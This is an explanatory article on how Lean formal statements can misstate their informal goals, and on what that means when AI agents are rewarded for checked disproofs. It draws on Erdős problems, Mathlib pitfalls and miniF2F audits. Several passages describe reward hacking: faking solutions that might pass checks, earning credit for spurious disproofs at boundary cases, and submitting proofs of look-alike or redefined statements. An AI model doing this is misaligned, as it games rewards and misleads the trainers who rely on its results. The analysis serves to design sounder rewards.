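# Faithfulness of formal specifications when rewarding machine-checked impossibility

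## What a machine-checked disproof establishes

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, claims and proofs explicitly enough for the program to check every step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to verify difficult theorems, and engineers use them to show that software meets its requirements. AI developers also use them to train language models. The model writes a proof, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and the result serves as the model's reward, without a human grader.

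The same machinery can reward an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task over many steps, for proving that a task is impossible. The agent could submit its proof for checking and receive a reward, much as it would for a solution. But the proof is about a formal version of the task, which a person or a program translated from ordinary language. If the translation is inaccurate, the original task may still be possible.

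The *informal goal* is the task or claim as people mean it, and the *formal statement* is the version a proof checker can read. A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses what the informal goal means. Otherwise, it is a *misformalization*. *Specification error* is a broader term for the same fault in any formal domain, including software and planning.

### Lean and its kernel

Much of the research uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users rarely begin from nothing. They import Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose size Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, put at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. A formal statement in Lean looks like this:

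```lean
theorem sub_then_add (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n := sorry
```

The line names the theorem, introduces a number n of type `Nat` (the natural numbers, starting from 0) and states the claim after the colon. The proof belongs after `:=`, where the word `sorry` is a placeholder for now. Lean accepts any claim with `sorry` as its proof, even a false one, so it prints a warning wherever a theorem depends on it. Benchmark builders publish problems in this form, and a solver has to replace `sorry` with a real proof.

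People and models write most proofs with *tactics*, commands that search for a step or assemble one automatically. Tactics can be elaborate, and some have bugs. These bugs do little harm because every tactic has to output a full proof in Lean's core logic. The *kernel*, a small program that only checks proofs, rejects that output if it is invalid.

In Lean, disproving a proposition p means proving "not p", written `¬p`. Lean defines `¬p` as `p → False`, where `False` is a proposition with no proof. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so a proof of `¬p` shows how any proof of p would yield a contradiction. The kernel checks it like any other proof and has no separate verdict of "false". A failed attempt to prove p does not count against p. A *checked disproof* is a proof of `¬p` that the kernel has accepted. Other formal tools produce comparable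 evidence. For example, a constraint solver can output a log from which a second program confirms that no timetable meets the constraints. An *infeasibility certificate* is any machine-checkable evidence that a formally stated task has no solution.

### Why a trainer would pay for impossibility

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and often only success earns any. *More* (2026) is a recent example. A model invents tasks about programs and then attempts them. A correct answer earns the solver 1 and a wrong one 0. For inventing a task, the model earns

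R = g · 1[p̂ > 0] · (1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the share of eight attempts that succeeded, g is 1 for a well-formed task and 0 otherwise, and the middle factor is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Hard tasks pay best, until a task is so hard that all eight attempts fail. Then it pays nothing, the same as a malformed one. As a filter against junk this makes sense. But it lumps "too hard for now" together with "impossible", and a solver that recognised an impossible task could not earn anything by reporting it.

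On an impossible task, an honest report earns 0. If a fake solution has some small probability ε of passing the checks, faking earns ε on average, which is more than 0 however small ε is.

In some collections of tasks, agents meet impossible ones quite often. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses an earlier benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems that asked for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, which a program could then test. Its makers estimated that 10 to 40% of the problems had no solution of the required form, so a model could work on one of those forever. Adamczewski and Bloom built their own benchmark on 68 open conjectures from Paul Erdős's problem lists. They let a model prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can still finish the task when the conjecture is false.

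Trainers can also reward a bare declaration that a task is impossible. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), a model earned +1 for marking an unsolvable problem as unsolvable, lost 0.5 for marking a solvable one as unsolvable, and got 0 for inventing a solution to an unsolvable problem. The penalty stops the model from giving up on everything. The scheme works only where the trainer already knows which problems are unsolvable, and the evidence for that can be weak. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. This is sensible, but a route that no run tried might still exist.

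*Disproof credit* is the reward an agent receives for a checked disproof. It is attractive because a proof of impossibility covers even the approaches nobody has tried, and because the trainer doesn't need to label each problem as solvable or unsolvable beforehand. However, it relies heavily on the wording of the formal statement.

### A disproof in two lines

The Lean line above is false, even though it looks like a fair translation of the informal goal "subtract one from n, then add one, and you get n". That goal is trivially true for ordinary integers.

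The reason is the type `Nat`. Subtracting one natural number from another must, in Lean, give a natural number again, and there is no natural number below zero to give. Lean's designers settled this by cutting subtraction off at zero, so that 8 − 20 is 0. The same expression can thus have two values depending on the type of its numbers: in the examples of Lean's *Natural numbers*, 5 − 10 comes to 0 over the naturals and to −5 over the integers. Now put n = 0 into the theorem. First 0 − 1 gives 0, then 0 + 1 gives 1, and 1 is not the 0 we started from. In Lean the disproof takes two lines:

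```lean
theorem sub_then_add_false : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n - 1 + 1 = n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The word `fun` opens a function, as the definition of negation requires, that takes a supposed proof `h` that the equation holds for every n. Applying `h` to 0 gives a proof that 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The tactic `decide` evaluates that equation, finds it false, and turns the calculation into a proof of its negation. `absurd` combines the two proofs into a proof of `False`. So any proof of the original theorem would lead to a contradiction, and the kernel accepts the disproof.

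The symbol ∀ ("for all") matters because the original theorem lists n before the colon, which in Lean makes it a claim about every n. The correct negation is therefore that not every n works. Negating only the part after the colon would give the claim that *no* n works, which is false because n = 1 works.

To repair the statement, one can change `Nat` to `Int`, Lean's type of integers, or keep `Nat` and add the hypothesis that n is greater than 0. Either change makes the statement provable, so the disproof above no longer applies.

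The disproof is correct, but it is a *spurious disproof*, meaning a sound checked disproof of a misformalized statement whose informal goal is true or achievable. The fault is that the statement does not match the goal, and the same Lean code could match a different goal. Suppose a programmer has a counter that stops at zero and wants to know whether stepping down and then up always restores the count. The statement with `Nat` is faithful to that goal, and the same two lines are a correct and useful answer.

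### Valid, matching, faithful

Before rewarding a disproof, a trainer needs to establish separately that the proof is valid, that it proves the exact statement given, and that this statement expresses the goal.

The kernel's check almost settles whether a proof is valid. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), on a large mathematical collaboration carried out in Lean, warns of soundness bugs, which are faults in the kernel that would let someone prove `False` and therefore anything. Such bugs are rare but do occur. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the method the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources was never vulnerable. That method uses several independently written kernels, so a bug in one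 is not enough to get a false proof accepted.

An agent can submit a valid proof of the wrong theorem. It might prove a statement that only resembles the one set, or redefine subtraction so that the statement looks the same but means something different. Statement-comparison tools are meant to catch both. The best known, Comparator, accepts a submission only if its theorem and every definition the theorem depends on are identical to the trainer's copy. For a disproof, the trainer's copy has to include the negated statement, with the ∀ inside the negation.

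Neither tool checks whether the formal statement is faithful to the informal problem. Comparator compares one formal statement with another, and the informal goal is not in the file. Lean's developers write in their manual that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Even after the strictest check they offer, they list human error in the trainer's own copy among the remaining assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) similarly calls the kernel a "trust boundary". The informal problem and its translation come before that boundary and the scoring comes after it, so all three need checking by other means.

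A mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning can come from the definitions as easily as from the statement itself. The line `mul x y = mul y x` reads as saying that the order of multiplication does not matter, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that a proof of it does not establish this if the `mul` in the file is not really multiplication. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a subtler example, an imaginary library in which `IsPrime(p)` means that p is prime and greater than 3. Under that definition, one can correctly prove that every `IsPrime` number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6, although the primes 2 and 3 do not. One could also correctly disprove the claim that some even number satisfies `IsPrime`, and a reader who trusts the name would conclude that 2 is not prime.

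Comparing the formal statement with the intended claim would settle the matter. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) allows that "a person or an agent" could do this. The comparison takes little work for one line about subtraction, but much more when a statement draws on a library that nobody has read in full. A new version of the library can also make it necessary to repeat the comparison.

*The Equational Theories Project* calls a verified proof of a flawed statement mathematically meaningless. That seems a little too strong. The disproof of n − 1 + 1 = n establishes a fact about truncated subtraction, and the counterexample will help whoever has to repair the statement. But the disproof has no bearing on the informal goal, and the trainer meant to reward results that do.

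### When the goal and the statement disagree

An informal goal may or may not be achievable (or true, if it is a claim), and its formal statement may be provable or refutable. These combinations have different consequences for a reward.

| | Formal statement provable | Formal statement refutable |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal goal true or achievable** | Genuine solution | Spurious disproof |
| **Informal goal false or impossible** | Hidden impossibility | Genuine disproof |

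The subtraction example belongs in the top right cell. If disproofs earn credit, the agent is rewarded for disproving the formal specification of an achievable task, and the task is left undone.

In the bottom left cell, a wrong statement hides a real impossibility. Ozols (2024), a newcomer to Lean, ran into such a case by accident and asked on Lean's public chat, in *Seeming contradiction*, why Lean had accepted a proof that a − N · ((a + b) / N) is never negative. With N = 1 and b = 1, the expression is a − (a + 1), which is −1 in ordinary arithmetic. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that subtraction over the naturals stops at zero, as in the example above, so the result can't be negative. Had this been an agent's task, the agent would have earned full reward for "proving" a falsehood. An honest agent that noticed the falsehood could not have earned disproof credit, because nobody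 can refute a statement that has a proof unless Lean's logic is itself inconsistent. *Vacuous statements*, which hold whatever their conclusion because their hypotheses can never all be satisfied, can cause the same problem.

The table sorts cases only by outcome, so the two "genuine" cells include some verdicts that are correct by luck. A conjecture may be false because of a counterexample with a thousand digits, while a careless formal version of it fails at n = 0. An agent that finds the failure at zero is rewarded for a correct verdict but has learned nothing about the conjecture. Similarly, when a conjecture is true, its formal version may be easier to prove than the conjecture itself. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research-level statements in Lean led by Google DeepMind, includes an audit that found 14 of 100 statements unfaithful. Three of these were weaker than the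 intended claim, so a prover could have earned credit for proving less than the problem asked. Four could not be proved as written, whether or not the original claim was true.

Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Lean's classical logic includes the law of the excluded middle, so one can prove "p or not p" for every p. That proof does not show which of the two holds, and there may be no proof of either one alone. A classic example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets and is undecidable both from the usual axioms of set theory and from Lean's. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that problems in their benchmark could be undecidable too. One candidate is the problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. Mathematicians know that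 the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the axioms may not settle which. An agent given an undecidable statement can earn neither a solution's reward nor disproof credit, however long it works.

Far more often, the agent fails to find a proof or disproof that may well exist. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems resolved none. An agent that fails in this way has no evidence of impossibility, and a trainer who rewarded it for reporting impossibility would again be rewarding claims without evidence.

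## How a formal statement comes to differ from the goal

Some formalization errors turn a true claim into a false one, which an agent can disprove. Others only make the claim easier to prove, so an agent cannot disprove every misformalized statement.

*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 misformalizations that its contributors have fixed in a collection of 7,559 Lean statements. It sorts these errors by origin into three levels, which divide further into six types. At the *translation* level, the informal text was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version was wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the text was accurate but left out details that a specialist would fill in. At the *source* level, the text itself did not express what its author meant.

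| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean version has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a hypothesis from the text | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooked how Lean defines a type or an operation | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text relies on a convention that the Lean version lacks | 23 |
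| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as authors repeated it | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 |

Translation accounts for 252 (87%) of the 291 errors, but these are only the errors that somebody noticed. The project regularly runs automated provers over the collection, which are good at exposing statements that are suspiciously easy to settle. Noticing a source error usually takes a reader who knows what the author intended, so the 16 source errors may well be an undercount.

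The types also overlap. In Erdős Problem 128, the source had "subgraph" where Erdős meant "induced subgraph", which includes every edge of the original graph between the chosen vertices. Without "induced", the problem is trivial. The contributors filed this under implicit conventions but note that it could equally be a reporting error, since Erdős's own paper includes the word.

### Misreading Lean

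Problem 1054 shows what one bracket can do. For each n, let f(n) be the smallest m such that n is the sum of the first few divisors of m. For example, f(6) = 5, because 5 has the divisors 1 and 5. Erdős wanted to know whether the ratio f(n)/n grows beyond every bound. Here are the faulty and the corrected versions, in the notation the project used at the time:

```lean
-- faulty
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤) ↔ answer(sorry)
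-- corrected
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤ ↔ answer(sorry)
```

`EReal` is the type of real numbers with plus and minus infinity added, and `⊤` is plus infinity. `atTop.limsup` takes the upper limit of a sequence as n grows. The solver replaces `answer(sorry)` with `True` or `False` and proves that the answer is right.

In the corrected version, the bracket closes after `n`, so the function returns the number f(n)/n. In the faulty version, it closes after `⊤`, so the function returns the proposition "f(n)/n is infinite". Lean accepts this because it orders propositions, with `False` below `True`, so a sequence of propositions also has an upper limit. That limit is true exactly when the proposition holds for infinitely many n. But f(n)/n is one ordinary number divided by another, which is never infinite, so there is a short proof that the answer to the faulty question is no,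 whatever the answer to Erdős's question.

Semantic errors are far more common. The code in these cases often looks right to a mathematician:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The first line introduces a property of polynomials with integer coefficients. The second line requires `f.coeff i`, the coefficient of xⁱ, to be odd for every natural number i. The polynomial 3x² + x + 5 should qualify, since its coefficients 5, 1 and 3 are all odd. But for i ≥ 3, Lean returns the coefficient 0, which is even, so the polynomial fails. Every other polynomial fails for the same reason, because its coefficients are 0 above its degree. Writing `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree` fixes this by checking coefficients only up to the degree.

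The next example comes from group theory. One can build up a group from a few elements, its generators, and in the standard definition the growth function counts the elements that take at most n steps to reach. The group has polynomial growth if some bound of the form C · nᵈ holds for that count. The faulty definition contained this condition:

```lean
∃ (C : ℝ) (d : ℕ), C > 0 ∧
  ∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
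```

The first line requires a positive constant C and an exponent d, and the second compares the growth function with the bound at every n. In the integers, with steps of 1 and −1, one can reach 2n + 1 integers in at most n steps, and 3n bounds this count for every n ≥ 1. At n = 0, however, the count is 1 (the starting point) and the bound is 0. Any positive exponent d fails in the same way. With d = 0 the bound is a constant, because Lean defines 0⁰ as 1, and only finite groups stay below a constant. The definition therefore covered only finite groups, although it was meant to cover a large and much-studied class of infinite ones. The contributors changed `∀ n : ℕ` to `∀ n > 0`.

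Mathlib's own concepts can mislead too. Problem 274 is about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces, and its first Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. When the pieces are subgroups, `Partition` combines them into the subgroup they generate, which can be much larger than their union. For example, the horizontal and vertical axes generate the whole plane, since every point is the sum of one point from each axis, but their union is only a cross. The contributors eventually wrote their own definition. *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) lists similar traps, including distance in `Fin n → ℝ`, a natural way to write n-dimensional space. Mathlib defines distance there as the largest difference in any coordinate, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at distance 1 instead of √2.

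A typo in a Lean statement can go unnoticed because Lean may treat an undeclared name as a new hidden variable, unless the writer switches that feature off. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that machine-written statements with this mistake can pass Lean's checks, and that the mistake surfaces only when someone tries to prove the result and finds it trivial or impossible.

### Default values

Many semantic errors arise because a Lean function must return a value of the stated type for every input. This rule leads to truncated subtraction, and it also makes division of natural numbers drop the remainder, so 10 / 4 is 2 in Lean.

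Over the rational and real numbers, 10 / 4 is 2.5, but division by zero still needs a value, which Lean's library sets to 0. For the same reason, its real-valued square root function returns 0 for −1.

Setting 1 / 0 = 0 does not lead to a contradiction, because the law that b · (1 / b) = 1 applies only when b is not zero, and no other law of arithmetic determines what 1 / 0 is. In *divide by zero*, Wayne defends the convention as consistent but grants that nearly all mathematicians use the everyday definition. The convention also saves work. Kevin Buzzard gives (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c as the standard example in a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the record of Lean's public chat. Both sides are 0 when c = 0, so people can use the equation without proving each time that c is not zero.

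A formal statement can differ from the goal when its writer assumes ordinary arithmetic. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in *autoformalization* (machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language), warns that truncated subtraction is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. For the natural numbers a = 3 and b = 5, truncated subtraction gives a − b = 0, so |a − b| is 0 instead of 2, the distance the writer expects.

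Converting to integers prevents truncation only if it happens before the subtraction. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Ben Eltschig explains that `(a - b : ℤ)` and `(a : ℤ) - b` both convert the numbers first and then subtract. `((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)` subtracts first and then converts the truncated result.

The type may even depend on the answer. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the solver has to fill in a number. The natural number 0 and the rational number 1 are both correct, because Lean evaluates 1 / 2 as 0 in the natural numbers and as one half in the rationals. Lean uses both sides of the equation to choose a type, so the solver's answer determines which numbers the statement is about. To prevent this, the project now declares the type of the answer in advance.

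Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that flag these patterns wherever the file does not visibly rule out the bad case. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, the checkers flagged 1,518 divisions and 796 subtractions, though not all of these are errors.

### Wrong quantifiers and missing hypotheses

Misrepresentation is the largest class, and even a writer who understands Lean can commit it. In Problem 944, Erdős asked whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with certain properties, including that it needs exactly k colours for adjacent vertices to differ.

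```lean
-- faulty
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
-- corrected
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

`SimpleGraph V` is the type of graphs whose vertices are the members of V. Erdős's question allows any number of vertices, but the faulty version takes V from a declaration earlier in the file, which fixes the vertices before k is chosen. If V has three members and k = 4, no suitable graph exists, because a graph with three vertices never needs four colours. The corrected version lets one choose V along with the graph.

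A missing hypothesis can do the same damage. *Formal Conjectures* includes a conjecture that was disprovable until a contributor restored a condition from the informal text. The effect is easy to see in a smaller example. Suppose the goal is "if b is not zero, then dividing a by b and multiplying by b gives a", and someone writes:

```lean
theorem div_then_mul (a b : ℚ) : a / b * b = a := sorry
```

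The brackets introduce two rational numbers but don't exclude b = 0. When a = 1 and b = 0, Lean evaluates 1 / 0 as 0 and then 0 · 0 as 0, so the equation becomes 0 = 1. Adding the hypothesis `(h : b ≠ 0)` before the colon fixes the statement. *FormalRx* uses the same omission to illustrate a missing premise.

Not every missing hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise from a textbook by Sheldon Axler about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The reader has to find a subspace U that T maps onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero). They call the condition "finite-dimensional", which the Lean version leaves out, essential. That seems to be a mistake, because in any vector space some subspace shares only the zero vector with the null space and together with it spans the whole space.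 That subspace can serve as U. In infinite dimensions the argument needs the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version is more general than the exercise but still true, so no agent could disprove it.

### What the source leaves out

The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of open problems. In the 58th, A and B are sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, and the question is whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B is composite (greater than 1 and not prime). The first Lean version read:

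```lean
∀ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N),
  (N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ) ≤ (A.card : ℝ) →
  (N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ) ≤ (B.card : ℝ) →
  ∃ m ∈ (A + B), m.Composite
```

The first line covers every positive integer N and every pair of subsets of the numbers from 1 to N. The two middle lines require each set to be large enough, where `A.card` is the number of elements in A. The last line requires at least one of the sums to be composite.

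The first formal version fails for N = 1. Let A and B both contain only the number 1. Each set is large enough, because 1^0.49 is 1, and their only sum is 2, which is prime. No specialist would count this as an answer to Green's problem, since a condition like N^0.49 is conventionally about large N. The correction replaces "for all N" with `∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop`, which means "for all N beyond some point". The writer of the first version translated the words faithfully enough but left out this convention, which supplies part of their meaning.

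An error in reporting a problem can also be as small as two missing words. Problem 918 is about graphs with infinitely many vertices. The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, and the next two are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal asked for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs *at most* ℵ₀. A 1969 paper by Erdős left out "at most", and a draft Lean version followed that wording, which requires every such subgraph to need exactly ℵ₀ colours. No graph meets this condition, because a subgraph may leave out all the edges, and then one colour is enough. The 1968 paper considers only induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between their vertices. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, found a trivial solution to the 1969 wording even with that restriction.

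### Which errors allow a disproof

The logical effect of an error matters more to a trainer than its origin. A formal statement is too weak if the goal implies it but it does not imply the goal. If the goal is true, a weaker statement is also true, so it cannot have a spurious disproof. Neither can a vacuous statement, because it has a proof. Spurious disproofs can arise only when the statement is stronger than the goal or is about something else.

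A missing condition can make a formal statement weaker or stronger. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list missing hypotheses among the errors that make a statement weaker and easier to prove. That is correct if the condition was on something the solver has to find, because the solver then has more to choose from. If the condition was on something given, omitting it makes the statement stronger, because the theorem has to hold in more cases, and one of them may be a counterexample. The formal version of Green's problem omitted the condition that N, which is given, is large, and this made the statement refutable.

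Extra conditions have the opposite effect. *CriticLean* (2025), which trains a model to criticise formal translations, lists added assumptions as an error that can oversimplify a problem. One example is a specific numerical value that the problem never mentions. An extra assumption about something given leaves fewer cases to prove, while an extra requirement on the object the solver has to find may mean that no such object exists.

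No polynomial satisfies the faulty definition of odd coefficients, so any theorem that begins "if f has odd coefficients" is vacuous, and any theorem that concludes that such a polynomial exists is refutable. Checking the definition once would prevent both problems, but someone who reads only the theorem is unlikely to notice either.

Another common error is replacing one concept with a similar one. *CriticLean* gives the example of writing "pointwise convergence" for "locally uniform convergence", a stricter requirement on a sequence of functions. The standard theorem that a locally uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous becomes false with pointwise convergence. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on converge pointwise to a function that is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1. If convergence were a theorem's conclusion rather than its hypothesis,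 the same replacement would only make the theorem easier to prove.

Some statements are neither stronger nor weaker than the goal. *CriticLean* also mentions formal statements that count ordered tuples where the problem is about unordered combinations. The right answer to the original problem is then usually wrong for the formal version, so an agent could refute the equation that contains it. Other changes are milder: of the 14 statements out of 100 that the *Formal Conjectures* audit found unfaithful, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still sensible problems, at least as hard as the originals.

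One statement can also contain several errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in the benchmark ProverBench about the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The informal text sets u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which swaps x and u; the left side should be u + x√3. The Lean version repeats this mistake, omits the definition of u, and requires the formula to hold for every n instead of for some n. An agent can refute it with x = 1, y = 0, u = 0 and n = 1, which satisfy the first equation but turn the formula into 1 = 2 + √3. The same values would still refute the statement if only the swapped letters were corrected, because u and n would remain unrestricted.

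Zero and the smallest cases recur in these examples. Mathematicians often leave out trivial cases without saying so, because human readers ignore them anyway. Many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1, while Lean starts at 0, where default values also tend to apply. If a set is empty, a claim about all its members is automatically true, and a claim that it has a member is automatically false.

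Boundary cases can also make a statement vacuous. An earlier problem in the benchmark CombiBench was about a sequence with smallest period N, and the Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and it counts as a period of every sequence because a shift of 0 changes nothing. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, so the theorem could be proved regardless of its conclusion.

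When disproofs earn credit, errors at boundary values are especially troublesome because they are easy to exploit. A counterexample at N = 1 takes a line or two of arithmetic, which a tactic can often do by itself. An agent looking for a disproof will probably try such values before it has any insight into the problem.

### Sources with more than one reading

In the examples so far, the goal was clear enough to show where the formal statement went wrong, but often it is not. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and that Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Formalizing a problem requires more of this work, because a statement in Lean must either include each condition or leave it out.

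Problem 978 is about a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients that does not factor into simpler ones. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no integer greater than 1, raised to the power k − 2, divides it. The literal answer is no, because when k = 3 the exponent k − 2 is 1, so no integer greater than 1 may divide f(n). Then f(n) must be 1 or −1, and a cubic polynomial takes each of these values at most three times.

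A higher degree does not remove the difficulty. Consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

The polynomial f has degree 5 and does not factor. The product of five consecutive integers is divisible by 120, and so by 8. Hence 8 = 2³ divides every value of f, and none of them is 3-power-free.

The question on the website changed after several attempts to formalize the problem. It now requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and for every prime p, some value of f must not be divisible by p to the power k − 2. An earlier Lean version, in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, allowed k = 3 and imposed the condition on primes for the power k − 1 instead of k − 2. The degree-5 polynomial above meets this weaker condition, because 16 does not divide f(0) = 8. An agent could therefore have used it to refute the Lean version without learning anything about the current question.

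Some of the missing conditions were in the original paper. *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdős, 1953) opens by assuming that the coefficients have no common factor and that the leading coefficient is positive. These assumptions apply throughout the paper, so someone who copies only a theorem will miss them. Google DeepMind has since added the positive leading coefficient to its Lean statements of the known results. The condition about common factors does not need to be stated separately, because Lean counts 2 · (x³ + 2) as a factorization when the coefficients are integers.

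Even the repaired question reflects a choice to exclude every degree that is a power of two. This looks stricter than necessary, because the condition on primes already deals with polynomials whose values all share a forbidden divisor. The exclusion rules out n⁴ + 2, for instance, which is the subject of a separate question in the same problem.

Problem 728, the one "mathematical" error in the count, was harder to interpret. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The question was roughly whether a + b can exceed n by more than C log n, for a given constant C, while a and b are both larger than εn for a small ε. The problem as stated allowed the easy choice a = b = n. Both products are then n! · n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large.

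Nobody believed that Erdős had meant this, but the wording did not settle what he had meant. Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version, obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. People on the website's forum discussed which version was intended and concluded that Barreto had only a partial result. By 6 January he had used the same systems to prove the version they had settled on.

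More than one condition would exclude the trivial solutions. Sothanaphan mentions requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. The Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* instead caps the excess, requiring it to lie between C log n and C′ log n for any larger constant C′. These conditions define different problems, since limiting only a and b would allow a much larger excess. The final theorem happens to satisfy both. In its note on the theorem, Google DeepMind cautiously says that it "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

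In Problem 731, Erdős wanted a "reasonable" function that describes a certain quantity, and the difficulty was the word "reasonable". Li (2026), in *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity*, replaced it with a precise condition and solved the resulting problem. Li names the condition in the title, so readers can judge whether it is what Erdős had in mind.

With sources like these, it would be unfair to call the first Lean version a blunder. Disproving a literal reading can still show that the question needs another condition, as it did for Problem 978, but it does not settle the remaining readings. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to add several Lean versions of an informal claim whose meaning is in doubt. An agent may then disprove one version while another is still open, and the trainer has to decide which version the reward was for.

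## Error rates found in miniF2F and other benchmarks

In audits of Lean benchmarks, the reported share of unfaithful statements ranges from about 5% to 60%. Part of this variation is real, because some benchmarks were checked far more than others. The rest arises because the auditors counted different things.

Besides unfaithful statements, auditors count *false* statements, which are mathematically wrong, and *unprovable* ones, which have no proof in Lean. Every false statement is unprovable, and in school and undergraduate mathematics nearly every unprovable statement is false, though an undecidable statement would be an exception. Only false statements can have a spurious disproof, so their number matters most when giving credit for disproofs. Most of these benchmarks consist of known results, so a false statement in them is almost certainly a misformalization.

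### miniF2F and its repairs

Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu released miniF2F in 2021 to let people compare provers on a shared set of competition problems. Its 488 problems come from textbooks and from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Half are for testing and half for validation. The first release had only formal statements. Other researchers added informal texts later, so a problem's informal text and formal statement can each differ from the original problem and from each other.

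The original Lean statements were in Lean 3, and several groups ported them to Lean 4, often making corrections. The developers of Kimina-Prover, a language model trained to write proofs, fixed five theorems whose errors had made them unprovable. Google DeepMind tests AlphaProof on its own copy. According to the copy's description page, *MiniF2F*, it contains none of the statements known to be false, and it strengthens many others to match the English text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions and note that papers often do not specify which one was used. Two of the copies they checked have 485 problems instead of 488, so the denominator of a score can vary.

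Provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, according to *Formal Conjectures*. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) omits the benchmark from its evaluation of a new prover because modern models have nearly saturated it.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found 13 unprovable statements among the 244 test problems in the original version of miniF2F, so the highest possible score on that version is 94.7%. Scores of 99% must therefore come from repaired versions. These scores imply that hardly any false statements remain in those versions, since a false statement has no proof. But they are not evidence that the statements match the contest problems, because proving a statement that is easier than the contest problem also counts towards the score.

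### An audit of all 488 problems

Ospanov and colleagues judged miniF2F as if an AI system were entering a mathematics contest, where it would receive each problem in ordinary language and get no marks for solving an easier one. They therefore checked every formal statement and informal text by hand, using the original contest wording where they could, and rewrote any that did not match.

Their paper gives several totals that are easy to confuse. More than half of the problems had a discrepancy between the text and the formal statement, and the error could be in either. About 40% of the formal statements contained an error. They changed over 300 Lean statements, or more than 61%, but some of those changes only made a problem more like the contest version, for example by removing the answer from the statement.

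The 40% roughly matches three groups on which they later tested provers:

| Group | Test | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Simplified | 40 | 48 | 88 |
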